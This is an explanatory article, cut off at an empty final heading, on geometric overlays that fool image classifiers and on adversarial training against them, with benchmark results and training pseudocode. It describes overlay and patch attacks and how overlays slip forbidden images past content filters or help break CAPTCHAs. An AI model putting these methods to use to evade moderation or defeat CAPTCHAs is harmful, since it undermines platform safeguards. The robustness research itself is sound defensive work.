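# Adversarial training of vision models against geometric overlays, and its limits

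## What geometric overlays and adversarial training are

A geometric overlay is a visible pattern of simple shapes, such as a grid of half-transparent circles or squares, blended over a whole image. People can usually still tell what the picture underneath shows, but image classifiers, the programs that sort pictures into categories, often mislabel it. Adversarial training is a method for making classifiers harder to mislead. During training, developers alter images to push the classifier towards mistakes and pair each altered image with its correct label. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) reports wide agreement that no other defence works better in practice.

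However, researchers developed adversarial training to defend against changes too small for a person to notice. An overlay is a large, visible change, so the mathematics needs some adjustment before it applies to overlays.

### Classifiers, loss and adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, which run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), or from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore 150,528 numbers. The classifier uses them to compute a probability for every class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest probability. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, has ten. The computation depends on the classifier's weights, the millions of numbers that training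 adjusts.

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, 0.7 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts each weight to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss.

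In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) define adversarial examples as inputs with small but deliberately worst-case changes that lead a model to a wrong answer, often with high confidence. In their best-known example, altering each pixel value by 0.007, which is invisible to the eye, changes the classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. With ε at 0.007, an average weight of 0.01 and 150,528 inputs, the score rises by about 10.5, although no single pixel has changed noticeably. They argue that real networks,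 though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

Other researchers use the term "adversarial example" more broadly. In the master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) applies it to any change that misleads the model without changing the image's meaning, whether or not people can see the change. Overlays are adversarial examples only in this broader sense.

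Researchers in this field often measure a model's performance by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is reported with it.

### Why overlays came to be studied

The overlays in this literature come from CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to try to tell people from automated programs. A CAPTCHA has to be hard for programs and easy for people. Heavier distortion makes it harder for both, and past a certain point it no longer helps against programs. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment that Google described in 2014, in which people solved 33% of the most distorted text puzzles and a program solved 99.8%.

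Many websites have since moved to puzzles with photographs. hCaptcha, run by Intuition Machines, asks users to pick the images that match a label (*A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System*, 2021). In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) collected 1,600 hCaptcha images, labelled them by hand and ran standard classifiers on them. The best model got 94% right. The researchers found both faint noise and visible geometric patterns among the images that the models missed. They rebuilt the circle, diamond and square patterns in software and added their own "knit" pattern of overlapping diamonds.

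The researchers reasoned that a CAPTCHA designer doesn't need to hide the manipulation. Many pixels can change a great deal as long as people can filter the change out, which is easy with a regular pattern such as a grid. They inferred the patterns' purpose from the puzzles, and Intuition Machines may have had other reasons for using them. Xu and colleagues report a related argument from earlier work on CAPTCHAs, that changes people notice but tolerate are easier to generate than changes people cannot see, and harder for a program to remove.

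The 2024 study left it to later work to measure whether people can see through the patterns. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested six people on photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, with no time limit and 25 images at each level of difficulty. Average accuracy stayed above 93% even when the overlay was about half opaque. Because the group was small and the task was easy, this supports the claim that people can see through the patterns only for clear pictures of distinct objects. The test did not cover fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds.

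Most work on adversarial examples aims to protect the classifier. With CAPTCHAs, as Xu and colleagues point out, the classifier also belongs to the attacker, who uses it to get past the puzzle, so adversarial training would help break CAPTCHAs. The same training would help the defender in content moderation, where, as Jabary describes, someone lays a pattern over a forbidden image to get it past an automatic filter.

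### The overlay as a formula

Standard transparent blending describes an overlay in one line:

x′ = (1 − αm)x + αmc

Here x is the original value of a pixel and x′ is its value after blending. The pattern m equals 1 where a shape covers the pixel and 0 elsewhere, c is the shape's colour, and α is its opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully covering). In a colour image, the formula applies to red, green and blue separately, and c may differ between shapes.

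For example, a white shape (c = 1) at opacity 0.3 changes a fairly dark pixel from 0.2 to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44. This is an increase of 0.24, or about 61 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

Rearranging the formula shows that the overlay changes each pixel by αm(c − x). This change is zero between the shapes, and under them it grows with the opacity and with the contrast between the shape's colour and the pixel. The same overlay therefore changes a dark photograph and a bright one by different amounts. The formula also suggests why people can still read the image. The overlay multiplies the difference between two neighbouring pixels under the same shape by 1 − α, so that difference disappears only at opacity 1. At opacity 0.3, the picture under each circle keeps 70% of its contrast, with a uniform tint on top.

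An overlay has few free parameters: shape, density, position, colour and opacity. Jabary and colleagues combined the number of shapes per row and the nesting of shapes into a single density value from 0 to 100. Jabary later separated the two in his thesis. He created 96 patterns by combining shapes of 3, 4, 6 or 10 sides with 2, 4 or 10 shapes per row, one to four concentric outlines, and colour on or off. Zimmerli and colleagues also varied the colour scheme and rotated the pattern by 45 degrees.

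### Why the usual budget does not cover an overlay

Most research on adversarial examples lets the attacker add any perturbation δ whose size, in a chosen norm, is at most a budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, and ℓ0 counts how many values have changed. Bai and colleagues list the settings of several dozen adversarial training studies, all of which use the ℓ∞ norm. Most of these studies set ε at 8/255, about 0.03, for CIFAR-10 and between 2/255 and 16/255 for ImageNet.

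The pixel in the example moved by 61/255, more than seven times the common budget of 8/255. A white shape over that pixel would need an opacity below 0.04 to stay within that budget. The weakest overlays for which Jabary and colleagues report results have an opacity of 0.1, which already shifts the same pixel by 20/255. A guarantee of robustness within the usual budget therefore does not cover the overlay. A model with such a guarantee may still withstand overlays, but the guarantee is no reason to expect it to.

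Handwritten digits are a partial exception. For MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, researchers commonly allow ε = 0.3, which would permit a change of 0.24. Goodfellow and colleagues justify such large values by noting that each MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits easily.

Raising ε for photographs too, until overlays fit inside it, would not extend the guarantee to strong overlays. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey field, from which no classifier could recover the label. At an opacity of 0.66, close to the highest that Jabary and colleagues used, a white shape changes a black pixel by 0.66, so a budget wide enough for that overlay would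 also admit the grey field. The overlay leaves the picture readable because it changes pixels in a restricted pattern. A limit on the size of the change does not restrict the pattern, so overlays need their own set of allowed changes.

### What the attacker controls and what the attacker knows

A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model. Some attackers in this position can submit images and see its outputs, while others prepare their images on a different model and rely on transfer, the tendency of images that fool one model to fool others. Three quite different attacks involve visible shapes, and it is easy to mistake a result for one for a result for another.

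An attacker can use a fixed or random overlay without knowing anything about the classifier. They pick a pattern, or choose its parameters at random, and lay it over every image. Zimmerli and colleagues use a similar threat model, in which the attacker has no access to the architecture, weights or gradients but can change an image by any amount as long as it keeps its meaning.

To search the overlay's parameters, an attacker tries many combinations of shape, density and opacity and keeps the most damaging one. This requires feedback from a model, but not necessarily from the target. Jabary and colleagues searched on one classifier and applied the settings they found to other classifiers. Repeating the search for each image is more demanding, because the attacker needs either many queries to the target or a good stand-in for it.

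In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker chooses the patch's pixel values. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced part of an image with an opaque patch and used gradients to adjust its pixels until classifiers output a chosen class. They varied the patch's position, size and angle at random during optimisation so that it would work in any scene. In one demonstration, they put a printed sticker next to a banana, and the classifier classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. The optimisation requires white-box access to at least one model. For a black-box version, they optimised the patch on four models and tested it on a fifth.

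In the blending formula, a patch has opacity 1, a pattern m that covers a single region, and a c that is a small picture with every pixel free to vary, rather than one colour. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels gives the attacker 7,500 numbers to tune, compared with a handful for an overlay. A patch also erases the part of the image beneath it. Occlusion, which hides part of an image behind opaque pixels, does the same, but may involve no optimisation (a plain grey square is enough). Researchers have studied patches and occlusions far more than overlays, but these differences limit how much we can learn about overlays from that work.

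### Adversarial training as a minimum of a maximum

Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training in the form that most later work has adopted:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbol θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, x for an image, y for its correct label, and E for the average over the images. S is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows, such as all those with an ℓ∞ size of at most 8/255. The inner part is a search for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most on a given image. The outer part is a search for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. If the loss on an image is small for every perturbation in S, no allowed attack succeeds on that image, but the formula implies nothing about perturbations outside S.

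For a neural network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at a practical cost, so training relies on approximations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Each pixel value moves by exactly ε, upwards if that raises the loss and downwards otherwise. For a linear model with two classes, this step gives the worst case. A deep network's loss is nonlinear between the original image and the edge of the budget, so a single step can miss the worst point.

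Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps. It starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, pulls back any pixel that has exceeded the budget, and computes a new gradient for the next step. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Seven steps in the same direction would move a pixel by 14, so pulling pixels back is essential. After each search, the training program updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary ones. It has to search again for the next batch because perturbations that worked against the old weights may fail against the new ones.

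Whether an attack takes one step or many matters in both training and testing. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so testing it only with FGSM would have overstated its robustness by about ten points. Networks that they trained on FGSM examples with a large budget fitted the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

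It is uncertain how close PGD comes to the true maximum. For several images, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points, and the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could still exist.

Training against overlays replaces S with the set of images that the blending formula can produce. The inner maximum then runs over shape, density, position, colour and opacity. Colour and opacity vary smoothly, so the training program can still use gradient steps for them. The number of sides and the number of circles per row must be whole numbers, so the program has to try candidates one by one. The experiment with restarts was reassuring, but it tested small perturbations spread freely over all pixels and would need repeating for this very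 different set.

Overlay augmentation takes less computation because it skips the search and trains on overlays drawn at random. This replaces the maximum over overlays in the formula with an average. For small perturbations, the substitution works badly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on MNIST digits with random noise of the same size as their FGSM perturbations, and it still misclassified 86% of FGSM examples, compared with 89% with no such training and 18% with adversarial training. Random noise raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so the effects largely cancel out.

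Training on random examples is more promising for overlays than for changes to individual pixels. A circle tints all its pixels in the same direction, and it has so few parameters that a modest number of random draws can come near most combinations, which is impossible in a space of 150,000 independent pixel values. Random draws also take less computation than searching for the most harmful overlay for each image. Zimmerli and colleagues call their procedure adversarial fine-tuning, but the settings they list include no such search, only fixed or random overlays on half of the training images.

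## How far overlays lower the accuracy of ordinary models

Overlays lower the accuracy of some models far more than others. When a grid of circles at opacity 0.55 covers ImageNet photographs, ResNet50, an older network that researchers still use as a baseline, misclassifies 99.6% of those it would otherwise get right. SwinV2-L, a larger and more recent network, misclassifies 12.2% of such photographs. Neither model was trained against overlays. These numbers come from a benchmark of 36 models by Zimmerli and colleagues, which extended an earlier one by Jabary and colleagues. The two studies share two authors, so they are not independent.

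### The 2024 benchmark

Jabary and colleagues list nine models. They looked for open-vocabulary models that run on consumer hardware, according to Jabary's thesis. An open-vocabulary model compares an image with written labels, such as "church" or "golf ball", and picks the label that fits best. The best-known example is CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, according to *Robot Visions* (2026), a study of programs that solve CAPTCHAs.

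The photographs came from ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. The researchers ran three experiments, all with the density of the pattern fixed at 70 out of 100:

- The first used 5,000 full-size images and opacities from 0.19 to 0.66.
- The second started with 2,000 full-size images and kept only those that every model classified correctly, so accuracy without an overlay was 100%.
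- The third used all of the roughly 10,000 images, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, a common size for CAPTCHAs. Accuracy without an overlay ranged from 84.6% to 93.6%.

The reported measures are Acc@1, the share of images whose true class is the model's first guess, and Acc@5, the share whose true class is among its first five guesses. The table shows how many percentage points the models' Acc@1 fell in the second and third experiments at opacity 0.5.

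| Model | Circles, full size | Diamonds, full size | Squares, full size | Circles, 128×128 | Diamonds, 128×128 | Squares, 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 62.1 | 34.4 | 55.9 | 83.2 | 60.6 | 73.5 |
| EVA02 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 41.7 | 70.2 | 55.3 | 70.0 |
| ResNet50x64 | 59.9 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 80.1 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| ViT-H-14 | 49.4 | 7.4 | 31.5 | 85.6 | 32.9 | 78.9 |
| ViT-L-14 | 29.9 | 11.7 | 26.6 | 67.1 | 42.8 | 60.1 |
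| RoBERTa-B | 90.1 | 61.1 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 70.5 | 82.8 |
| RoBERTa-L | 62.9 | 25.1 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 59.7 | 86.2 |

### Opacity, pattern and resolution

Accuracy losses grow faster than opacity. On full-size images, circles lowered ViT-H-14's accuracy by 1.0 point at opacity 0.1, 4.2 at 0.2, 11.8 at 0.3, 27.6 at 0.4 and 49.4 at 0.5. The change to each pixel grows only in proportion to opacity, so the model seems to tolerate weak overlays and then fail quickly as they get stronger. Some information about the object survives even at opacity 0.5, where Acc@5 fell by only 28.3 points, so for about a fifth of the images the true class was no longer the model's first guess but was still among its first five.

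Circles lowered accuracy the most for most models. Jabary and colleagues conclude that diamonds are the least harmful of the three shapes at any opacity, but in their own figures for ResNet50x64 at opacity 0.5, diamonds lowered accuracy more than circles or squares did. The "knit" pattern had a much smaller effect. In the first experiment, at opacity 0.66, it lowered the accuracy of the five models tested by between 8.0 and 27.6 points, while circles lowered it by between 63.4 and 80.2.

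Circles may do more damage partly because they change the picture more, but the choice of shape also seems to matter. The researchers' image-quality score, which measures how closely the altered picture resembles the original, allows a rough check, though it may not capture every kind of change. At opacity 0.31, circles reduced the score to 0.31 and pushed the true class down an average of 53 places in the models' ranking of possible classes. Interpolating between the published values suggests that, at the same score, diamonds would push the true class down about 27 places and squares about 45. The knit pattern, at nearly the same score, pushed it down fewer than four.

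The overlays lowered accuracy much more on small images. ViT-H-14's accuracy loss from circles at opacity 0.5 rose from 49.4 to 85.6 points, which left it with an accuracy of about 7.5%. ResNet50x64 lost 63.5 points at an opacity of only 0.2, compared with 19.7 on full-size images. Some of the extra loss may come from difficult pictures rather than image size. The full-size test left out every picture that any model got wrong without an overlay, and so probably most of the difficult ones, while the small-image test kept them all. RoBERTa-B with circles and squares is the one apparent exception, because it classified only 84.6% of the small images correctly without an overlay and so had less accuracy to lose. Circles lowered that figure by 84.3 points.

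### Weak points of the 2024 benchmark

Jabary and colleagues write in their abstract that overlays reduce Acc@1 by more than 50 points for all models. This is true of circles at opacity 0.5 on small images, where the smallest loss was 67.1 points, and of circles at opacity 0.66 on full-size images for the five models in that test. It isn't true of circles at opacity 0.5 on full-size images, where three of the seven models in the table lost fewer than 50 points and ViT-L-14 lost fewer than 30. The knit pattern never caused a loss close to 50 points.

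The abstract also mentions "supposedly robust" models, and the paper applies that description to the two RoBERTa models in particular. It cites a paper about a text encoder for them, a network that turns sentences into numbers and cannot classify images by itself. The names most likely refer to image-text models that use RoBERTa to process their labels. The researchers don't report any adversarial training for these models, so their large losses in accuracy are not evidence that adversarial training fails against overlays. Jabary tested a ResNet-50 with adversarial training but excluded it from the results because it performed poorly, and gives no figures. The benchmark therefore has no published result for any model known to have been adversarially trained.

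Two of the nine models may be the same network. "DFN5B-CLIP-ViT-H", a model from Apple, and "ViT-H-14" match to two decimal places in every accuracy table that includes both. They differ slightly only in a table that reports confidence on small images. If the researchers ran one network under two names, their evidence that overlays transfer across models comes from eight models.

A more serious problem is that the researchers ran no human test and relied instead on the quality score, a weighted average of four standard measures of similarity between two images: structural similarity (35%), peak signal-to-noise ratio (25%), a learned perceptual distance called LPIPS (25%) and cosine similarity (15%). They chose the weights themselves, without checking them against human judgements. The formula in Jabary's thesis also doesn't specify how to convert two of the measures before averaging them.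 Signal-to-noise ratio needs converting because it is measured in decibels, and LPIPS because it rises as two images become less alike.

The overall score for each overlay is the sum of this quality value, which lies between 0 and 1 in the published results, and the number of places the true class falls in the model's ranking. For circles at opacity 0.66, the quality value is 0.07 and the fall is about 311 places. Quality therefore has almost no effect on the score, and one of the overlays that altered the pictures most scores highest. This makes the score unsuitable for choosing CAPTCHA overlays, because people must be able to solve a CAPTCHA.

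The settings came from a search on a single CLIP model with 5 to 20 images per combination. Jabary reports that this search favoured diamonds, although circles were more damaging in the full benchmark. Adding FGSM noise to the overlays generally made the results worse in the search, but so few images provide only weak evidence about combined attacks.

### Thirty-six models on the full ImageNet test

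Zimmerli and colleagues avoided several of these problems by using the complete ImageNet validation set, with all 1,000 classes. They report the attack success rate, the percentage of images a model classifies correctly without the change and misclassifies with it. Besides circles and a more flexible set of polygon overlays, they tested:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast and brightness
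- objects cut out of their photographs and placed on black or noisy backgrounds
- ImageNet-C, a collection of corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects
- ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet objects

Averaged over the 36 models, the success rate was 49.0% for circles and 45.2% for polygons, compared with 26.2% for corruptions, 23.0% for new backgrounds and 8.0% for colour shifts. An overlay was the most damaging change for every model. These rankings depend partly on the strengths the researchers chose, since a fainter overlay or a heavier blur would have changed the order.

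The loss of accuracy also depends on the test images, so a loss measured on one set of photographs is a poor predictor of the loss on another. The 2025 study includes a ViT-H-14 trained on Apple's DFN-5B data, which appears to be the same network as in the 2024 benchmark or a close relative. With circles, it failed on 59.6% of images at opacity 0.43 and 86.8% at 0.55. In the 2024 benchmark, ViT-H-14 failed on 49.4% of full-size images at opacity 0.5. That benchmark used ten distinct classes and only pictures that were easy for every model, which probably explains most of the gap.

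The success rate of polygon overlays against SwinV2-L depended more on the type of polygon and the number per row than on the number of concentric copies. At opacity 0.5, triangles in rows of four had a success rate of 7.9%. Drawing five concentric triangles instead of two barely changed this (8.2%), while using hexagons raised it to 17.6% and putting seven triangles in each row raised it to 25.8%. Hexagons in rows of seven reached 47.2%, although circles had hardly affected the same model.

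DINOv2-G, the largest model in a family that Meta trained without labels, had the opposite weakness. It failed on 26.6% of images under the strongest circles, more than twice SwinV2-L's rate, but on only 18.3% under the hexagons in rows of seven. Which model is more robust depends on the overlay, so a test with only one of these patterns would have given the wrong ranking for the other pattern.

### Model size, training data and curation

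Zimmerli and colleagues fitted formulas to show how the average success rate over all six groups of changes depends on the number of training images and on the number of parameters, or weights. Taken separately, the two fits are:

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(training images)

success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(parameters)

A tenfold increase in data therefore goes with a reduction of about 3 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in model size with a reduction of about 13. But developers usually train larger models on more data (the correlation in this sample is 0.59), so each formula partly captures the effect of the other variable. The researchers also fitted both together:

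success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

The effect of data almost disappears in the joint formula. Over the study's range of training sets, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the first formula predicts an improvement of about 13 points and the joint formula only 2. The researchers give no error bars, so the remaining effect may not differ from zero. They argue that the separate formulas are still useful because nobody trains a huge model on a tiny dataset. This is reasonable for predicting how robust a typical model will be, but it doesn't show that training a given model on more images would protect it.

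These formulas also average over blur, paintings and colour shifts, so they are a poor guide to the effect of overlays in particular. Comparisons within a family of models are more informative. The four DINOv2 models all used the same 142 million images, and the average success rate of circles fell from 60.2% for the smallest, with 23 million parameters, to 13.4% for the largest, with 1.1 billion. The effect was weaker in SigLIP, an image-text family from Google. The rate for circles was 44.3% for the smaller model and 40.4% for the larger, which has more than four times as many parameters, although the rate for polygons fell from 55.5% to 23.2%. The larger SigLIP model also uses bigger images, which may have helped.

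A model's size alone doesn't make it resistant to overlays. PaliGemma, the largest model in the study with 2.9 billion parameters, failed on an average of 66.7% of images overlaid with circles. SwinV2-L, with 198 million parameters and 14 million training images, failed on 9.5%. The study doesn't separate the effect of SwinV2's architecture from that of its training recipe, so the reason for its resistance to circles is unknown.

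Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that careful selection of training images matters more than their number. Their main evidence is that overlays had their lowest overall success rate, 10.3%, against DINOv2-G, which slightly outperformed SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images. Yet the smallest DINOv2 model was trained on the same carefully selected images and did badly against circles, so selection cannot be the whole explanation.

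The researchers compared four CLIP models of similar size. The model trained on DFN-2B, a dataset filtered for quality, was among the two best at handling colour shifts but the worst under the strongest circles, with an attack success rate of 87.7%. A model trained on 400 million less strictly filtered images did slightly better, at 83.0%. The researchers suggest that the filter removed photographs of partly hidden objects, so the model never learned to recognise them, but they didn't examine the dataset to check. An EVA02 model did best, at 69.8%, but its architecture differs from that of the others, so its training data may not explain its lead.

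More training data can also help against one overlay but not another. Zimmerli and colleagues compared two versions of BEiTv2, one of which had additional training on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with many more classes. The extra training reduced the success rate of hexagons in rows of four from 77.9% to 49.9%, but the rate for rows of seven stayed at about 69%.

### Comparison with people

Zimmerli and colleagues also gave five models the task from their human test. One of the models was a ResNet50 they had fine-tuned on overlays. The photographs came from ImageNette, and the overlay was the pattern of hexagons in rows of seven. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

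| Opacity | People | DINOv2-B | CLIP ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-16 | ResNet50 | Fine-tuned ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 0.25 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 98.2 | 89.3 | 99.1 |
| 0.38 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 52.1 | 97.4 |
| 0.50 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 69.1 | 59.5 | 26.2 | 87.2 |

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people were more robust at every opacity, but the table supports this only at 0.5. At 0.25, three of the models scored higher than the human average, and at 0.38 the fine-tuned ResNet50 still did. Six people each judged 25 images per level, giving 150 answers, so a difference of two points is three answers. People's lead of six to seven points at opacity 0.5 is more substantial, but is still only about ten answers.

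The comparison with people left out the strongest ordinary models, so it is unknown whether people would outperform them. On the full ImageNet test, the same overlay at opacity 0.5 fooled DINOv2-B on 60.2% of images and DINOv2-G on 18.3%. With only ten classes, DINOv2-B's error rate was 13.5%. DINOv2-G would presumably make fewer errors than that, and might match the human participants. The comparison also left out the circles that lowered accuracy so much in both benchmarks, so nobody has measured how well people recognize images covered by them.

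### Current multimodal models and CAPTCHAs

Nobody appears to have published a test of how 2025 or 2026 multimodal models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, handle photographs with geometric overlays. PaliGemma is the closest to these models in the 2025 benchmark, but Zimmerli and colleagues froze it and trained a simple classifier on its internal features instead of asking it questions. Its poor result may therefore not reflect what the complete system can do.

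Studies of CAPTCHA solving offer only indirect evidence. In *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025), GPT-4o solved 40.0% of hCaptcha puzzles and Gemini 36.7% when asked directly. On reCAPTCHA, Google's rival system, they solved 40.0% and 33.3%. The results don't separate puzzles with overlays from those without. The similar scores don't suggest that hCaptcha's images were harder to recognise, but such a small test could easily miss a difference. The percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 puzzles of each type.

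Later work suggests that difficulty depends mainly on the type of task. The models in *MCA-Bench* (2025), including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved less than 2% of one kind of puzzle and over 90% of another, even with several attempts at each. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven multimodal models on 18 types of real CAPTCHA. The models reliably solved tasks that mainly require recognition, at a cost and speed similar to a person's, but had more trouble with precise positions and multi-step spatial reasoning. *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (2026) also reports strong object recognition but weak localisation and mental rotation.

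An overlay makes recognition harder, which is the part of the task that these models do best. They may therefore be able to recognize pictures despite the overlay, as DINOv2-G largely did, or they may fail at high opacity like most of the image models in the two benchmarks. The CAPTCHA results don't show which will happen, because a model can score well on clear photographs and still fail when an overlay is added. ResNet50, for example, classified 99.9% of the ImageNette pictures correctly without an overlay and 26.2% with one.

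The overlays on real websites may also have changed since researchers collected them. Jabary reports that hCaptcha altered its defences almost weekly during the six months he studied it, and added puzzles that require reasoning or marking out parts of an image. Other CAPTCHA designers use faint noise instead of overlays. In *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, Litman and Hajaj (2026) compute noise from a classifier's gradients and try to keep it as inconspicuous as possible. Unlike a fixed grid of circles, their method needs access to a model and a separate calculation for every image.

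## Training on overlaid images

The natural way to protect a classifier such as ResNet50 from overlays is to add correctly labeled overlaid photographs to its training data. This adds only a few lines to an ordinary training program. Developers must still choose which overlays to use, how strong to make them and how many images to leave clean, and these choices affect what the model learns.

### One training step

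Training proceeds in small steps, each on a batch of images. For every image in the batch, the program first decides at random whether to leave it clean. If not, it draws the parameters of an overlay, renders the pattern and blends it with the image. The model then predicts a class for each image, and the program compares the predictions with the true labels and adjusts the weights. In pseudocode:

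```
for each batch of images x with true labels y:
    for each image in the batch:
        with probability q, leave the image clean
        otherwise:
            draw sides, shapes per row, position, colour c
            draw opacity α between 0 and α_max
            render the pattern m
            image = (1 − αm) · image + αm · c
    loss = average cross-entropy of the predictions against y
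    θ = θ − η · (gradient of loss with respect to θ)
```

Here q is the share of images that stay clean, α_max is the highest opacity allowed, θ stands for the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

Suppose the image shows a church and the program draws white triangles at opacity 0.25. If the model gives "church" a probability of 0.33 on the blended image, the loss is 1.1. The label is still "church", so the update adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The model receives only the blended pixels, not the triangles' positions or colour.

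*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) describes a version of the same loop that uses opaque masks instead of overlays. The program leaves each image whole with probability q and otherwise hides parts of it behind two masks. It also multiplies the brightness of every image by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. It places one of the two masks more often near the centre of the image, presumably because a traffic sign carries its symbol there. Developers could similarly use overlays more often in the colours or opacities that cause the most errors.

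### Choosing the overlay

The simplest method is to draw the overlay at random. Over many steps, the model learns to keep its average loss low across the overlays the program can draw. A more demanding method draws k random overlays for each image, computes the loss for each and trains only on the one with the highest loss. With k = 1 this is the same as the first method, and as k grows it approaches the worst-case training that Mądry and colleagues describe.

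Suppose three overlays give losses of 0.4, 1.1 and 2.3 on the same photograph. The model's probabilities for the true class are then about 0.67, 0.33 and 0.10. If the program picks an overlay at random with equal probability, training lowers the average loss, which is 1.27. If it picks the worst overlay, it trains the model only on the one with a loss of 2.3.

Cross-entropy already gives hard examples more weight, so the difference is smaller in practice than it looks. A model computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the true class's score is 1 minus that class's probability, which gives 0.33, 0.67 and 0.90 for the three overlays. Even with random draws, the hardest overlay therefore contributes nearly half of the total gradient on that score, and the easiest about a sixth.

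Minimising the average loss and minimising the maximum loss can still lead to different weights. For example, one possible update might change the three losses to 0.2, 0.6 and 2.2, and another might change them to 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5. The first update gives the lower average (1.0, compared with 1.1), but it mainly makes the model more confident on overlays that it already handled fairly well. The second gives the lower maximum (1.5, compared with 2.2), but leaves higher losses on the two easier overlays.

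Which update is better depends on how people choose overlays. Someone trying to evade a content filter can test several overlays and post whichever version gets through, so the maximum loss matters more. If the overlays people use are unrelated to the model's weaknesses, the average loss matters more.

Drawing only a few overlays (a small k) will find harmful ones but seldom the worst. If a tenth of all overlays are especially damaging to an image, a single draw finds one of them 10% of the time, three draws 27% and ten draws 65%. Each extra draw requires one more run of the model.

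Gradient search replaces some of this trial and error with calculation. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss rises as pixel i of the blended image gets brighter. The blending formula then gives the effect of changing the opacity or the colour:

∂L/∂α = Σᵢ gᵢ mᵢ (c − xᵢ)

∂L/∂c = α Σᵢ gᵢ mᵢ

The program takes a few small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step it pulls the opacity and colour back into their allowed ranges. This is projected gradient descent applied to a handful of overlay parameters instead of thousands of pixels.

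The formula for colour also shows why an overlay gives an attacker less precise control than pixel noise. All shapes of one colour must change together, so the program sums gᵢ over every pixel they cover. If brightening would raise the loss at some of these pixels and lower it at others, the effects cancel. An attacker who can change each pixel separately avoids this cancellation.

Position is harder to search. With sharp edges, m jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary of a shape, so a very small shift changes nothing and the gradient is zero. Rendering the shapes with slightly soft edges avoids this, but the gradient then comes only from pixels near those edges. Moving a regular grid by one full spacing gives almost the same image, so the loss rises and falls repeatedly as the grid moves. A gradient search can easily stop at a minor peak, so trying several random starting positions would help.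 Whole-number settings, such as the number of sides, still require trial and error.

No published study appears to have compared these methods on geometric overlays, so it is unknown how close random draws come to a search.

### Clean images and the limit on opacity

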